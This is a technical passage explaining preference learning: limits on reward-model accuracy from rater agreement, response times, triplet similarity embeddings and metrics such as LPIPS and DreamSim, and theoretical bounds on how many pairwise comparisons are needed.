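Agreement limits how well any reward model can predict a single rater's choices. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks A over B. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible predictor always picks the more popular answer, and is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If average agreement over all pairs is a, the best possible accuracy lies between

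a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting a single rater's choice is between 73% and 84%. It is 84% if every pair splits raters 84 to 16, and 73% if raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A reward model with a held-out accuracy of 75% could therefore be at its ceiling or about nine points below it. This calculation assumes that raters come from one pool and judge independently, and that the model is not given the rater's identity.

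If every pair splits 84 to 16, using more raters per pair helps, and a perfect predictor matches the majority of three raters 93% of the time. If raters are evenly divided on some pairs, more raters don't help because those pairs have no majority opinion to find, and the predictor's match rate stays at 73%.

Before discussion, the TASTE researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, which puts the best possible accuracy between 53% and 62%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement with researchers outside it, which was 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but with about 70 pairs in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

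Baig and colleagues then kept pairs with a score gap of at least two points, including pairs of proposals written for different prompts, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left the 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The labels come from one researcher's scores, not from direct comparisons. Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so they estimated agreement by drawing a random score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and checking which was higher. Their accompanying blog post also gives a more usual measure, based on researchers who had scored both proposals. Agreement on that measure is 83%, but it covers only 50 pairs.

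Other researchers matched the labels 77% of the time, which is similar to InstructGPT's figures, but these pairs were selected for being clear. The best possible predictor could do at least as well as the researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best of the language models tested, matched the labels 60% of the time, so noise in the labels does not explain why it fell short of 77%.

### Response times

A rater's hesitation can reveal how strong a preference is without another question. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, treats a choice as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards A or B at a speed v, which equals the margin. The rater picks A when the total reaches b and B when it reaches −b. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, set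 out, this gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)) and mean decision time = b × tanh(bv) / v,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The mean time is b² when v is zero. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the score difference multiplied by 2b. A larger b represents a more cautious rater, who is slower but more consistent. With b = 1:

| Margin v | Chance of picking the better option | Mean decision time |
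|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Doubling the margin between two options from 2 to 4 hardly changes which one people choose, but it halves the time they take to choose. Response times therefore add the most information when preferences are strong. If we code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the margin is the average choice divided by the average response time. In simulations based on three real datasets, Li and colleagues found that using response times reduced mistakes in identifying a person's favourite option.

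*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the use of response times to neural reward models. The method estimated rewards for images more accurately than training on choices alone. However, both the choices and the times were simulated from the drift-diffusion model, so the test could not show whether real raters follow that model.

Response times can also help when raters disagree. Suppose three quarters of raters slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and a quarter strongly prefer B (v = −2). A wins 55% of the choices, yet the average margin favours B. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover the average margin by weighting each choice according to its response time, even if each anonymous rater answers only once. On real choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger,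 later ones, their method did as well as one given b in advance, while an estimate from choices alone stayed biased however much data was used. The main version of the method assumes that all raters have the same b; if they don't, a hasty rater can look like one with a strong preference.

Response times are harder to interpret for chatbot answers, because raters spend much of the time reading. Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within groups, such as one rater's choices, and treated faster choices as stronger preferences. With simulated times, their method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. With the real times in MultiPref it didn't help, possibly because raters were also filling in the extra questions about each answer. Agreement among MultiPref's four raters per pair was a better guide to preference strength. Using it raised accuracy on RewardBench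 2 by 3.0 percentage points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, although each of those pairs needed four people's judgements.

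## Learning what people see as similar

A reward model gives each option a single score, which cannot represent similarity because similarity is a relation between two items. Researchers instead assume a latent distance between every two items. Raters still make forced choices, such as whether a clarinet sounds more like a violin or a trumpet, and researchers assume that raters usually pick the instrument closer to the clarinet in this latent distance.

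### Turning triplet answers into a map

Ordinal embedding places each item as a point in a space with a few dimensions, so that the distances between points match as many of the raters' answers as possible. The method is "ordinal" because each answer gives only which of two distances is larger. Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, point out that finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large set of items. Researchers therefore use a smooth loss, a measure of misfit that a computer can reduce by moving the points a little at a time.

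Van der Maaten and Weinberger (2012), in *Stochastic Triplet Embedding*, built such a loss by giving each possible answer a probability. In their main method, t-STE, the strength of item j as a match for item i depends on their distance d(i,j):

π(i,j) = (1 + d(i,j)²/α)^(−(α+1)/2).

The probability that a rater finds i more like j than like k is then

P(i is more like j than k) = π(i,j) / (π(i,j) + π(i,k)).

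This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths calculated from distances. The researchers set α to one less than the number of dimensions, so on a flat map α is 1 and the strength is 1/(1 + d²). If the violin is one unit from the clarinet and the trumpet is two units away, their strengths are 1/2 and 1/5, and the model predicts that 71% of answers will favour the violin. The loss is the sum of −log P over all recorded answers. A computer starts from random positions and shifts the points to reduce this sum. Each answer in favour of the violin pulls it towards the clarinet and pushes the trumpet away.

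An earlier method, the crowd kernel, uses a different formula, which *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019) gives as

P(i is more like j than k) = (d(i,k)² + μ) / (d(i,j)² + d(i,k)² + 2μ),

where μ is a small positive constant. Setting μ to 1 turns this into the t-STE formula for a flat map. *Learning Concept Embeddings* (2015), which also released 950,000 similarity judgements about food dishes, contains a proof that the two methods are equivalent in two dimensions for certain settings.

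Van der Maaten and Weinberger also tried a simpler version, STE, in which the strength is exp(−d²). The difference matters most when an answer contradicts the rest of the data. Suppose the map puts the violin four units from the clarinet and the trumpet one unit away, but one rater has picked the violin. This answer adds 15 to the STE loss and 2.3 to the t-STE loss. If the violin is eight units away, the answer adds 63 and 3.5. A few odd answers can therefore distort an STE map badly, although van der Maaten and Weinberger describe STE's penalty for large violations as nearly constant. *Low-dimensional Data Embedding via Robust Ranking* (2016) attributes both methods' poor results on noisy data to the lack of a cap on these penalties.

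Predicting the answers well does not guarantee a good map. Van der Maaten and Weinberger tested several methods on 1,000 handwritten digits, using triplets they generated from pixel differences. On a flat map, every method correctly predicted between 63% and 66% of held-out triplets. When the researchers guessed each image's digit from its nearest neighbour on the map, they were wrong 66% of the time with t-STE and more than 80% with the other methods.

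The loss in ordinal embedding, unlike the Bradley–Terry likelihood, can have false minima, and *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) warns that the fitting can get stuck in one. However, Vankadara and colleagues ran about 500 experiments with ten methods and found that this was rarely a problem for the simple methods that move the points directly. These methods also beat more elaborate ones, including a neural network. When the answers had little noise, no method did better than soft ordinal embedding, whose loss for each answer is max(0, 1 + d(i,j) − d(i,k)). This loss is zero when the chosen item is closer by at least one unit.

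The triplets in those experiments came from data with known distances. Roads and Love (2020) used human answers in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*. They warn that when data are scarce, different starting positions can lead to maps that fit equally well but have different structures. They fitted three maps and averaged over them. More triplets reduce this problem, though the number needed grows somewhat faster than the number of items.

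### Features from a neural network

An embedding covers only the items that raters have compared, so a new instrument can't be placed in it until someone listens to it. A neural network avoids this limit because it can process an image that no rater has seen. Each layer of a network trained to recognise objects turns the image into a set of numbers called features, and the distance between two images can be measured as the distance between their features. Training on human choices then adjusts the features instead of placing points one by one.

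*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) did this for small image distortions. Software engineers often need to know how different two pictures look, for example when they compress photographs. Comparing pixels is a poor guide, because blurring changes a picture's look a lot but its pixel values only a little.

For a dataset called BAPPS, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original. Some distortions were standard, such as blur and noise. Others came from neural networks or from real software, such as programs that sharpen video. Raters took about three seconds per choice and made 484,000 choices in all.

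The distance that Zhang and colleagues trained on these choices is called LPIPS. To compare two patches, a computer feeds both through an existing network and collects the features from several layers. At each position in a layer, the features form a list with one number per channel. The computer scales each list to length one, subtracts one patch's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight for that channel, and adds up the squares. It then averages over positions and sums over layers:

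d(x, x₀) = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (y − y₀)‖²,

where y and y₀ are the scaled lists, w is the list of weights and ⊙ means multiplying item by item. In the lightest version, training changes only the weights w (1,472 of them in one network) and leaves the network itself alone. A small extra network converts the two distances in a triplet into a predicted probability for each choice, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices. If two raters disagreed about a triplet, the target is 50%.

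For testing, the researchers collected five choices per triplet and defined a 2AFC agreement score. On each triplet, a metric's score is the share of raters who picked the same version as the metric, so a match with four of five raters scores 80%. The overall score is the average across all triplets, and picking at random would score 50% on average.

Averaged over six test sets, pixel distance scored 63.2%, and three existing networks not trained on human choices scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. Adding the learned weights raised the networks' scores to between 69.2% and 70.0%. People scored 73.9%, which Zhang and colleagues calculated from the five votes with the formula for agreement between two raters, p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of votes for one option. This overstates agreement between two people, because it includes a one-in-five chance of comparing a vote with itself. Without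 those cases, two raters agree about 67% of the time, so LPIPS predicted a rater's choice slightly better than another rater would.

Most of this success came from the original features. On outputs of real software, the learned weights added 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Retraining a whole network on the human choices even lowered scores on these outputs. AlexNet's score, for example, fell from 65.0% to 64.3%, although it rose from 76.8% to 80.6% on the kinds of distortion used in training.

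Later metrics matched LPIPS without any human labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes one, the Perceptual Information Metric, as competitive with LPIPS on BAPPS. In *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data* (2025), Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from ordinary photographs. They defined the distance between two images by how differently the network corrects noisy copies of each, and they report that this distance predicts human judgements at least as well as leading metrics trained on them. For small distortions, human comparisons may be more useful for testing a metric than for training one.

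### Odd one out

How similar two objects seem depends on what they are as well as how they look. The largest early dataset of this kind uses THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object. Martin Hebart and colleagues showed people three images at a time and asked which was the most different from the other two. Picking the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra implies that the cat and the dog are the most similar pair. They collected 1.46 million responses from 5,301 people. To measure how consistent the answers were, they obtained 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets. They estimated from these that no model could predict more than about 67% of the answers.

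Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used these responses to test many vision networks. For each triplet, they found the two images with the most similar features and treated the third as the network's choice. A network's accuracy at naming objects in photographs barely correlated with its agreement with people (0.10). Its size and design also made little difference. The training data and objective mattered much more, and networks trained on images paired with text, or on larger and more varied collections, agreed with people better. Roads and Love had found something similar with 384,277 trials covering 50,000 photographs, in which people picked the two images most like a central image from eight candidates. More complex models that were better at naming objects did not match these judgements better.

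Muttenthaler and colleagues then adjusted the features. They multiplied each image's features by a matrix W, which stretches, rotates and mixes them, and took the product of two adjusted lists as the similarity S(i,j). The probability that image k is the odd one out is

P(k) = exp(S(i,j)) / (exp(S(i,j)) + exp(S(i,k)) + exp(S(j,k))).

This formula is called a softmax and is Luce's choice rule applied to the three possible pairs. The researchers chose the W that made the recorded answers most probable, with a penalty on large entries to limit overfitting. The adjustment improved agreement on new THINGS images and on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, so W had captured more than the habits of one group of raters or the details of one task. But it could not supply distinctions missing from the original features. Networks represented food and animals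 well, and sports equipment and royal objects poorly.

### DreamSim

LPIPS covers small distortions and THINGS covers kinds of object, but two pictures can also differ in pose, layout or the number of objects they show. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make 100,000 triplets whose images varied in these ways. Each triplet had a reference image and two alternatives, all generated from the same short prompt, such as "An image of a [category]". Raters picked the alternative more similar to the reference.

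The researchers wanted judgements that were nearly automatic and that everyone shared. They collected votes in ten rounds and dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. The final dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets, each with at least six unanimous votes and about seven on average. They then combined the features of three large vision models and retrained under 1% of each model's parameters. With d₀ and d₁ as the distances from the reference to the two alternatives, the loss when raters picked the first is

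max(0, 0.05 − (d₁ − d₀)).

The loss is zero once the chosen image is closer by 0.05. The resulting metric, DreamSim, matched the raters' choices on 96.2% of test triplets, compared with about 90% for the best single model before this training.

DreamSim's 96% on NIGHTS cannot be compared with the roughly 70% that LPIPS achieved on BAPPS, because the NIGHTS voting procedure removed most of the difficult cases. Six raters would all agree 3% of the time on a triplet that splits people evenly, and 26% of the time on one that splits them 80 to 20. DreamSim predicts people's choices very well where people agree, but NIGHTS provides little information about the four fifths of triplets that the researchers discarded.

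*When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations* reports that retraining vision models on the human similarity judgements in NIGHTS improved them on many other tasks but made them worse at some natural-image tasks that they had previously done well.

### Similar in what respect?

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity depends on the respect in which people compare things, as did Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner in 1993. If so, no single distance can capture similarity. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. Roads and Love observe that a bottle of beer is like a packet of cigarettes because both are age-restricted, and like a soda because both are drinks.

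Suppose a rater finds beer more like soda than cigarettes because both are drinks, soda more like cigarettes than beer because vending machines sell both, and cigarettes more like beer than soda because of the age limit. The first answer puts beer closer to soda than to cigarettes. The third puts cigarettes closer to beer than to soda, and the second puts soda closer to cigarettes than to beer. Together they require

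d(beer, soda) < d(beer, cigarettes) < d(cigarettes, soda) < d(beer, soda),

which is impossible. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, turn this into a general test. They prove that, ties aside, the three choice probabilities for three items fit some symmetric distance unless they form a cycle of this kind. Longer cycles can occur among four or more items even if every group of three passes. The test needs repeated answers to each question, with each item taking its turn as the reference, so an odd-one-out dataset cannot reveal whether people treat the reference differently from the items they compare with it.

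The creators of earlier datasets mostly tried to avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues used small patches, partly to give raters fewer meaningful things to compare, and Fu and colleagues kept only unanimous triplets. Van der Maaten and Weinberger took 22,310 survey judgements about which musicians are alike and removed inconsistent ones, leaving 9,107. They mention that some people might group Michael Jackson with the rapper 2Pac because both have died. That answer is noise if the goal is to recover genres, but it is still a good judgement of similarity.

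Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, instead asked raters to compare images in specific respects. To make each triplet of images, a language model wrote three variations of a description, such as three scenes of a dog in a park, and an image generator drew them. For each aspect on a list, such as the dog's pose, the lighting or the camera angle, raters marked the odd one out or answered "can't tell". They also chose the image that was most different overall. About five people judged each triplet, and the dataset has 1,044,495 votes on 24,342 triplets, or about 257,000 triplet-aspect pairs.

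The researchers used the votes to train a metric called TPIPS. It starts from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, and takes two images and the name of an aspect c. Its output is a similarity S(i,j | c), which enters the same softmax as in the THINGS work:

P(k | c) = exp(S(i,j | c)/τ) / (exp(S(i,j | c)/τ) + exp(S(i,k | c)/τ) + exp(S(j,k | c)/τ)).

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the prediction. If the three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 and τ is 0.1, the image outside the most similar pair has a 94% predicted chance of being the odd one out. The loss for a triplet and an aspect is −(y₁ log P(1 | c) + y₂ log P(2 | c) + y₃ log P(3 | c)), where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the shares of the votes that went to each image, so a split vote trains the metric to split the probability in the same way.

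On the test set, where guessing would match 33.3% of votes, DreamSim matched 50.5% and LPIPS 46.2%. The best general vision-language model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 58.4% by scoring the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. TPIPS, which was trained on the votes, reached 64.7%, reducing the gap to human consensus (67.5%) from 9.1 points to 2.8. Gemini did better, at 62.0%, when it was given all three images at once and picked the odd one out. Shah and colleagues found that people also do better when comparing than when scoring.

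The consensus figure has the same flaw as the human score for BAPPS. Wang and colleagues calculate it by drawing two votes at random from the same small set, so about a fifth of the time they compare a vote with itself. Two different raters would agree only about 59% of the time. TPIPS, at 64.7%, thus predicts a rater's answer better than another rater does, and the best possible score is somewhere between 64.7% and about 75%. More data of the same kind would probably not help much, because training on 60% of the data gave almost the same result as training on all of it.

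These results support Tversky's and Medin's claim about respects, but the dataset favours that conclusion. The researchers told the language model to vary several things at once and to make each image the odd one out in some of them. DreamSim gives the same answer whatever the aspect, so it was bound to be wrong often. The experiment shows that people's answers change with the question when pictures differ in several ways, but not how often this happens with ordinary pictures. When the question was about overall similarity, DreamSim did much better:

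| Metric | BAPPS | NIGHTS | Overall similarity, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 68.4% | 76.4% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 96.2% | 65.1% |
| Starting model for TPIPS | 65.2% | 87.9% | 60.1% |
| TPIPS | 67.3% | 94.0% | 66.5% |

LPIPS was trained on BAPPS and DreamSim on NIGHTS. TPIPS was trained on neither dataset, but it came close to LPIPS on BAPPS and to DreamSim on NIGHTS. A single distance can be adequate if the question about similarity is always the same. Specifying the respect in which images are compared gives a separate distance for each question.

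TPIPS was less successful on unfamiliar material. Wang and colleagues collected 16,249 votes on the outputs of 17 image-processing algorithms not used in training, including photo editors and programs that build a 3D object from one picture. Raters saw a reference and two outputs, and chose the output that was more like the reference in a given aspect. TPIPS agreed with them 79.3% of the time, 10.0 points below the consensus of about 89%, while its starting model was 15.8 points below. The consensus figure is inflated because it compares each vote partly with itself. Correcting for this lowers it to roughly 85%, leaving a gap of five or six points. GPT-5.4, a general model not trained on the votes, came within 1.4 points of TPIPS when it saw all three images.

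Naming one aspect to compare also does not fully stop other aspects from affecting the score. When the researchers asked TPIPS to compare pictures by the number of objects, it gave a picture with a different number of ducks a much lower score, as it should. But it also rated two ducks as more similar to another two ducks than to two objects of a different kind. TPIPS gives a pair of images the same similarity score in either order, so it cannot represent any effect that the choice of reference image has on people's judgements. Because language models proposed the aspects, the dataset may lack some that matter to people.

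## How many comparisons are needed in theory

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities. Three items have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four cases, so ranking three items sometimes takes a third comparison. One hundred items have 100! possible orders. The base-2 logarithm of 100! is about 524.8, so no method can guarantee the right order with fewer than 525 comparisons, even if every answer is correct.

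Ordinary sorting comes close to this limit. One method builds a ranked list one item at a time. It compares each new item with the middle item of the list, then with the middle item of the half where it belongs, and so on until it finds the new item's place. Ranking 100 items this way takes at most 573 comparisons, although there are 4,950 possible pairs. Most pairs can be skipped because of transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, nobody needs to compare A with C.

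### The cost of noise

Raters are inconsistent, so one comparison is not enough to show which item is better. Suppose the better item wins 75% of the time. Statisticians usually rule out an even split only when the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%, and the standard error is 0.5/√N for N comparisons. A gap of 25 points meets that threshold after about 15 comparisons. If the better item wins only 55% of the time, the gap is a fifth as large, so it takes 25 times as many comparisons, or about 385.

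With these numbers of comparisons, the test would detect the difference only about half the time, because the observed share falls below its expected value about as often as above it. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 29 comparisons for the 75–25 split and about 780 for the 55–45 split.

Picking the better of two items takes fewer answers than proving that they differ. A majority vote is right about 98% of the time with 15 answers if the pair splits 75–25, or with 385 if it splits 55–45. But sorting 100 items takes more than 500 such decisions, and a 2% error rate would leave several of them wrong. Getting all of them right with 95% probability takes about 50 repeats of each comparison if every pair splits 75–25, and about 1,400 if every pair splits 55–45. Repeats help only if the errors are independent, and one person may make the same mistake each time.

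Neighbours in a long ranking are usually even closer than this. If 100 items have Bradley–Terry scores spread evenly from 0 to 3, each item beats the one just below it 50.8% of the time, and distinguishing that rate from an even split takes about 17,000 comparisons. An exact ranking is therefore rarely a sensible goal. A more useful question is how many comparisons are needed to make the errors in the scores small.

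### Which pairs to compare

The errors depend on which pairs people compare as well as on how many. Suppose there is money for 4,950 comparisons of 100 items, all close enough in quality that every comparison is nearly a coin flip. The standard large-sample formula for the Bradley–Terry model gives these typical errors:

| Design | Comparisons of each chosen pair | Typical error of a score |
|---|---|---|
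| Every pair | 1 | 0.20 |
| Every item against one reference item | 50 | 0.28 |
| Each item against the next in a chain | 50 | 1.15 |

Comparing the two ends of the chain requires adding up 99 estimated margins, and their errors accumulate. With a shared reference item, any two items are at most two steps apart.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* turns this into a general bound. It treats the items as points in a graph and draws a line between any two that raters have compared. For n items and N comparisons, the expected total squared error of the scores is at most a constant times n/(λ₂N), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. This eigenvalue is the smallest possible average, over the comparisons, of the squared difference between the two items' scores, when all the scores add up to zero and their squares add up to one. In the chain, scores can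 rise slowly from one end to the other, so neighbours hardly differ although the ends are far apart. Comparisons between neighbours barely detect such a pattern, and λ₂ is tiny. If the graph has two unconnected parts, λ₂ is zero.

Carefully chosen pairs can link 100 items in 99 comparisons, but random pairs usually take more. Fang and colleagues explain that a random graph of n items becomes connected when it contains about log(n)/n of all pairs. For 100 items that is 4.6%, or about 228 pairs. The paper also reports that, in theory, the largest error among the scores shrinks to zero as n grows if the share of pairs is of this order.

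All this relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which describes the 4,950 choice probabilities for 100 items with only 99 free parameters. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows what can happen without such a formula. In the noisy sorting model, for example, the better item wins with the same probability however large the gap. Comparing every item with one reference then reveals only which items are above it and which are below, however often the comparisons are repeated. More generally, a connected graph is no longer enough if it contains a large group of items that raters never compare with one another.

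### Items with known positions

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) uses the example of an optician to explain why structure reduces the number of comparisons needed. An optician can find the right lens among a huge number of possible prescriptions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times. The optician knows how the lenses relate to one another, so each answer rules out many of them.

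In their model, each item has a known position in a space with d dimensions. The person has an ideal point somewhere in that space and prefers items closer to it. Asking whether A is better than B is then the same as asking on which side of a boundary the ideal point lies, where the boundary runs halfway between A and B. Together, the boundaries for all pairs cut the space into cells, and every point in a cell gives the same ranking. The number of possible rankings is therefore the number of cells, Q(n,d), which follows the rule

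Q(n,d) = Q(n−1,d) + (n−1) Q(n−1,d−1), with Q(1,d) = Q(n,0) = 1.

For large n, the number of possible rankings of n items in d dimensions grows like n^(2d). One hundred items have 4,951 possible rankings if they lie on a line and about 12 million if they lie on a plane. The minimum number of error-free comparisons needed to find the ranking is therefore 13 on a line and 24 on a plane, compared with 525 when any ranking is possible.

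Jamieson and Nowak's method takes the items in random order and pairs each new item with every earlier one. The person compares a pair only if the items' positions and the earlier answers do not already imply the result. After k items, the answers confine the ideal point to a small cell, and the chance that a new boundary crosses this cell is roughly proportional to d/k². With k boundaries to check, the expected number of questions about the next item is proportional to d/k. Summing over all n items gives an average total proportional to d log n. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the method never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

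The saving depends on choosing each question based on earlier answers. With random pairs, almost all possible pairs must be compared to identify the ranking for certain. For 100 items on a flat map, even 3,500 random pairs out of 4,950 give at most about an even chance of identifying it. Random pairs can still give a good approximate ranking, because a missing comparison may only leave the order of two neighbouring items in doubt. The next section covers how well query selection works in practice.

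The theory also assumes that the positions are known, the answers are consistent and all possible rankings are equally likely. In two or more dimensions, unlucky arrangements can require n − 1 or more questions.

Jamieson and Nowak tested a version of their method that handles inconsistent answers, using people's similarity ratings of 100 audio signals. For each signal, the task was to rank the others by similarity to it. When the method had to determine whether signal A ranked above signal B, it compared both with a series of other signals. If A ranked above another signal C, and C ranked above B, for example, that counted as a vote for A. Jamieson and Nowak took the signals' positions from maps they had fitted to the ratings.

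With a two-dimensional map, the method used 14.5% of the comparisons and ordered 31% of pairs differently from the ratings. With a three-dimensional map, it used 18.5% of the comparisons and ordered 29% of pairs differently. Rankings read directly from the maps disagreed with the ratings on 23% and 21% of pairs, so most of the error came from the maps rather than from asking fewer questions.

### Counting triplets

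When the items' positions are unknown, they have to be estimated from raters' triplet comparisons. One rule of thumb is that n items in d dimensions need about 2dn ln n triplets. For ten items on one dimension, this is about 46 of the 360 possible triplets.

Theory supports the form of this rule but not the factor of 2. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) proves that with random triplets and noisy answers, a number of triplets proportional to dn log n is enough to predict new answers nearly as well as the true map would. Going from 10 items to 20 multiplies this number by 2.6, while the number of possible triplets rises from 360 to 3,420.

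The constants in the proof are far too large to plan an experiment with. If the ten points lie within one unit of their centre, the main term of the bound for 46 triplets limits the map's average logistic loss only to 24 above the best possible, while guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69.

Researchers who need a reliable scale collect far more than 46 answers. In *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024), Pettini, Bogler and colleagues generated ten variants of each of 108 scenes, such as a fish in a coral reef, and used triplet comparisons to place each set of ten on a line. The 1,113 participants completed 288 trials each, which gave roughly 3,000 answers per set, about 65 times the rule of thumb and enough to ask each possible question eight times.

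### Rewards built from features

Nearly every response a reward model scores is new, so the model has no fixed list of items to rank. It can only work if the scores of some responses carry information about the scores of others.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proves a version of this for rewards that have only two values, good and bad. Suppose there are arbitrarily long lists of response pairs where, whichever response we call good in each pair, some reward under consideration matches all our choices. Then learning about some of the pairs reveals nothing about the others, so no finite amount of data is enough. If the length of such lists has a limit, a finite amount is enough.

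The simplest useful restriction is a linear reward. A response y to a prompt x has d features, φ(x,y), and its score is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(x,y). The features could be simple properties such as length. For a language model, they are usually the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the fitted weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

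√(average squared error of the margins on the N collected pairs) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N)),

where C is a constant and γ = 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)). Here L is the largest possible length of the feature vector and B is the largest possible length of the weight vector.

The bound depends on the number of features, not the number of possible responses, and halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The bound doesn't specify C, but when the margins are small, ordinary large-sample theory gives an error of about 2√(d/N) for d features and N comparisons. An error of 0.2 therefore takes about 1,000 comparisons with 10 features and about 400,000 with 4,000 features.

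The factor γ accounts for large margins, which are hard to estimate from choices. As LB rises from 1 to 5, γ falls from 0.20 to 0.007, and the bound requires almost 900 times as many comparisons. This is a worst case, since most pairs in a real dataset would have margins well below the maximum.

The bound assumes that the features are known and fixed, that the true reward is exactly linear in them, that L and B are finite, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT did not meet the first assumption, because its developers also trained the features.

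They obtain a similar bound for rankings of several responses. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, still leads to the right weights as the data grow, but fitting the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings gives smaller errors from the same large sample.

### Margin and connectivity

The linear bound covers errors on the pairs that raters compared. Developers also need the reward model to order other responses correctly. Whether it does depends on two further quantities, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026). They measure accuracy as the share of test pairs that the fitted score puts in the same order as the true score. This differs from held-out accuracy, which is also lowered by raters' inconsistency.

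The margin matters because a small error can't reverse a large gap. If the true margin between two responses is 1 and the estimate is off by less than 1, the order is still right.

Connectivity describes how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Suppose two reward models, f and g, give almost the same margins on every training pair but very different scores to the test responses. The training data then can't show which of them is right. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity by the worst such case:

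λ = the smallest value, over all f and g, of (average squared difference between their margins on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts).

When λ is large, any two models that agree on the training pairs must also roughly agree on the test responses.

For n items with separate scores, a single prompt and a test that covers all items equally, λ equals nλ₂, which links it to the bound in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. In the example with 100 items, λ is 2.02 for the design that compares every pair, 1.01 for the one with a shared reference item and 0.001 for the chain. For linear rewards, λ is low if some combination of features varies among the test responses but hardly differs within the training pairs. For example, if both responses in every training pair are equally polite, the choices can't be used to estimate the value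 of politeness.

The accuracy bound combines the two quantities. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ the largest value, over all k > 0, of [ P(|true margin| ≥ k) − D × complexity / (k²λ) ],

where D is a constant. The complexity term is larger for more flexible kinds of reward model and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

The derivation of the bound works for any threshold k. The model orders a pair correctly if the true margin is at least k and the error is below k. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of k or more is at most the average squared error divided by k². Low connectivity raises the limit on the squared error. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, 60% have a margin of at least 1, and the average squared error is 0.04. With k = 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy is 0.90 − 0.04/0.25, or 74%. If connectivity falls to a quarter of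 its value, the squared error could be 0.16. The better of the two thresholds is then k = 1, which guarantees only 44%.

This bound covers neural networks as well as linear rewards, but it is weaker. Its limit on the squared error typically falls as 1/√N, whereas the linear bound falls as 1/N.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on a small artificial problem with 16 items and a known score. Spacing the scores evenly while keeping the items in the same order improved accuracy, mostly when data were scarce. Connectivity fell when they made the rejected items nearly always very bad or very good. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected items to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

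### A test on four datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on 10,000 preference pairs from each of four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have many comparisons about safety, SHP comes from Reddit discussions, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Each reward model computed a linear score from the features of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose parameters stayed fixed. All the test pairs came from UltraFeedback.

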